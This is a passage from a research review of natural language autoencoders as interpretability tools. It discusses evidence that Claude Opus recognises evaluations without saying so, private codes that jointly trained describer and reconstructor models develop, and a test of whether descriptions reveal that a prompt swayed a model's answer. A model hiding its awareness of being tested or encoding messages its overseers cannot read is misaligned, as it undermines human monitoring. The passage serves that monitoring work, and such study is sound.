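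Claude Opus 4.7 could guess the same mistake from the problem and the wrong answer alone, so this example is weaker evidence than it seems that the description found the mistake's cause. The steering that seemed to confirm the description was also less specific than it appeared. Among 65 promising cases, edits to the description corrected Gemma's answer in 11, and directions taken from a different problem corrected it in 10. Disturbing the state was often enough to produce the right answer. This objection applies less to the rabbit edit, because a random disturbance is unlikely to produce "mouse".

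Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that a describer could infer things that the state doesn't contain. They speculate that it has less opportunity to do so than a model that sees the whole text, because it receives only one state. They also found that false claims were usually close to the text's subject, and that claims were more likely to be true when they recurred at several token positions. However, they could check only claims about the input text, so they couldn't verify a claim that Opus suspects it is being tested.

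For such claims, they changed the situation and checked whether the descriptions changed as expected. They counted a conversation as showing test awareness if any of 50 sampled descriptions mentioned a test. Only 4% of ordinary coding sessions met this standard, but the share was above 5% for 10 of 16 evaluations, including seven in which Opus never wrote that it suspected a test. In 11 evaluations, making the prompts more realistic lowered the share or left it unchanged. Adding a direction associated with being tested raised the share in all six evaluations where they tried it.

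These results show that the descriptions respond to something relevant. But the descriptions would also change with more realistic wording if the describer recovered the prompt's style and inferred for itself that the prompt looked like a test. Adding a direction for "test" is better evidence that the describer can detect that concept, but it doesn't show how the concept affects Opus's decisions.

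### Private codes between describer and reconstructor

Another problem is that training two models together can give words meanings that no reader shares. Suppose the describer writes "a red hat" whenever the state contains a dog, and the reconstructor learns to convert "a red hat" into the vector for a dog. The reconstruction is then excellent even though the description is false. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* calls this a private code.

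The paper looked for such codes in small synthetic worlds, where a program filled in a story template and the true content of every state was known. It changed one claim at a time and measured whether the reconstruction got worse, which would show that the reconstruction depended on that claim. In all five runs of standard training, describers developed false wording that the reconstruction depended on.

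Dingeto then swapped in a reconstructor that had never trained with the describer. The original reconstruction depended on between 53% and 89% of the claims that carried a code, but the new one depended on only 8% to 23% of them. The new reconstructor still depended on the true claims, so the drop wasn't simply due to worse reconstruction. This test is useful for any describer trained with a reconstructor, including a small describer.

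Reconstructions from a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but they measurably depended on only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims in the descriptions. Paraphrasing a description hardly affected the score, while hiding its content words ruined it, so the score depended mostly on the general subject. The 2% is a lower bound, because the method detected a topic known to be in the state only 28% of the time.

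Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden messages in their own NLAs by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, and they concluded that there was little evidence of hidden messages. This rules out codes that depend on exact wording or order. It is weaker evidence against codes like the red hat, because the hat would still be there after translation, and a reconstructor that understands French could decode it in the same way. More reassuringly, deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was noisy, so reconstruction quality is only weak evidence of which individual claims are true.

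Dingeto's remedy is to train the target differently. During training, small linear classifiers learn to predict chosen facts from the target's hidden states, and the target learns to keep those facts easy to read. In the synthetic worlds, new describers then stated the chosen facts correctly and the private codes disappeared. A finished model such as gemma-4-31B would need further training to benefit. The remedy also doesn't make the target use the facts. In one test, changing the states that held them barely affected the target's behaviour.

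Lancaster's describer can't develop a private code with a partner model, because it learned from human captions and Lancaster built the search separately. The same is true of the *Universal Activation Verbalizer* describers, because they learned from fixed reference answers. Giving a small describer a reconstructor would make causal edits easier, but training the two together could lead them to develop a private code.

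### Whether an influence changed the answer

An auditor often wants to know whether something in the prompt changed the target's answer. In *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence*, Sood tested this with two of the smaller released NLAs, one for a Qwen model and one for a Gemma model. The targets answered opinion questions with and without an influence, such as a claim that most people had chosen option C. Sood counted a target as swayed if the influence changed its answer to the suggested one.

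The describers received the hidden state at the end of the influenced prompt. Sood trained a simple classifier on the words in their descriptions and measured its performance by AUC, where 0.5 is guessing. On survey questions, the classifier identified the target's answer with an AUC of at least 0.98, and the direction of the influence with an AUC of 0.81 or 0.92 where there was enough data. It was much worse at detecting whether the influence had changed the answer, with an AUC of only 0.58 to 0.60. On another set of questions, the AUC for detecting a change was 0.83 to 0.92, but that set had only 32 distinct claims and the targets changed their answers much more often, which probably made the task easier.

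The states contained some of the missing information. For the claim about what most people chose, a linear probe on the same states scored 0.86, compared with 0.58 for the descriptions. For a user's stated preference, the probe scored 0.68 and the descriptions 0.60. The probe had an advantage because it was trained to answer one question, which the describer was never asked. It may also have relied on an indirect signal, such as how uncertain the target was, so its score doesn't show that the target represents the fact that it was swayed.

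Sood suspects that the training objective is responsible. Adding a true sentence about whether the target had been swayed didn't help the reconstructor any more than adding a false one, so training didn't reward the describer for writing it. This is plausible, but the reconstructor may also have failed to use the sentence because it was unlike the descriptions it was trained on.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't address this result, but they say that NLAs can't show how representations combine across layers or which algorithms a model implements. Determining whether an influence changed an answer also requires comparing two runs, and the describer receives a hidden state from only one.

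The hint task tests almost the same thing, and Qwen3-8B learned to predict what it would have answered without the hint, with 83% accuracy. So models can learn to report whether an influence mattered when their training includes the results of removing it. For a small describer, a researcher could run the target on thousands of prompts with and without an influence, then train the describer to predict the difference from the target's hidden state in the run with the influence. The describer would need to beat a version trained on the same prompts without the hidden state, because the hint results show that a model can often predict a change from the text alone.
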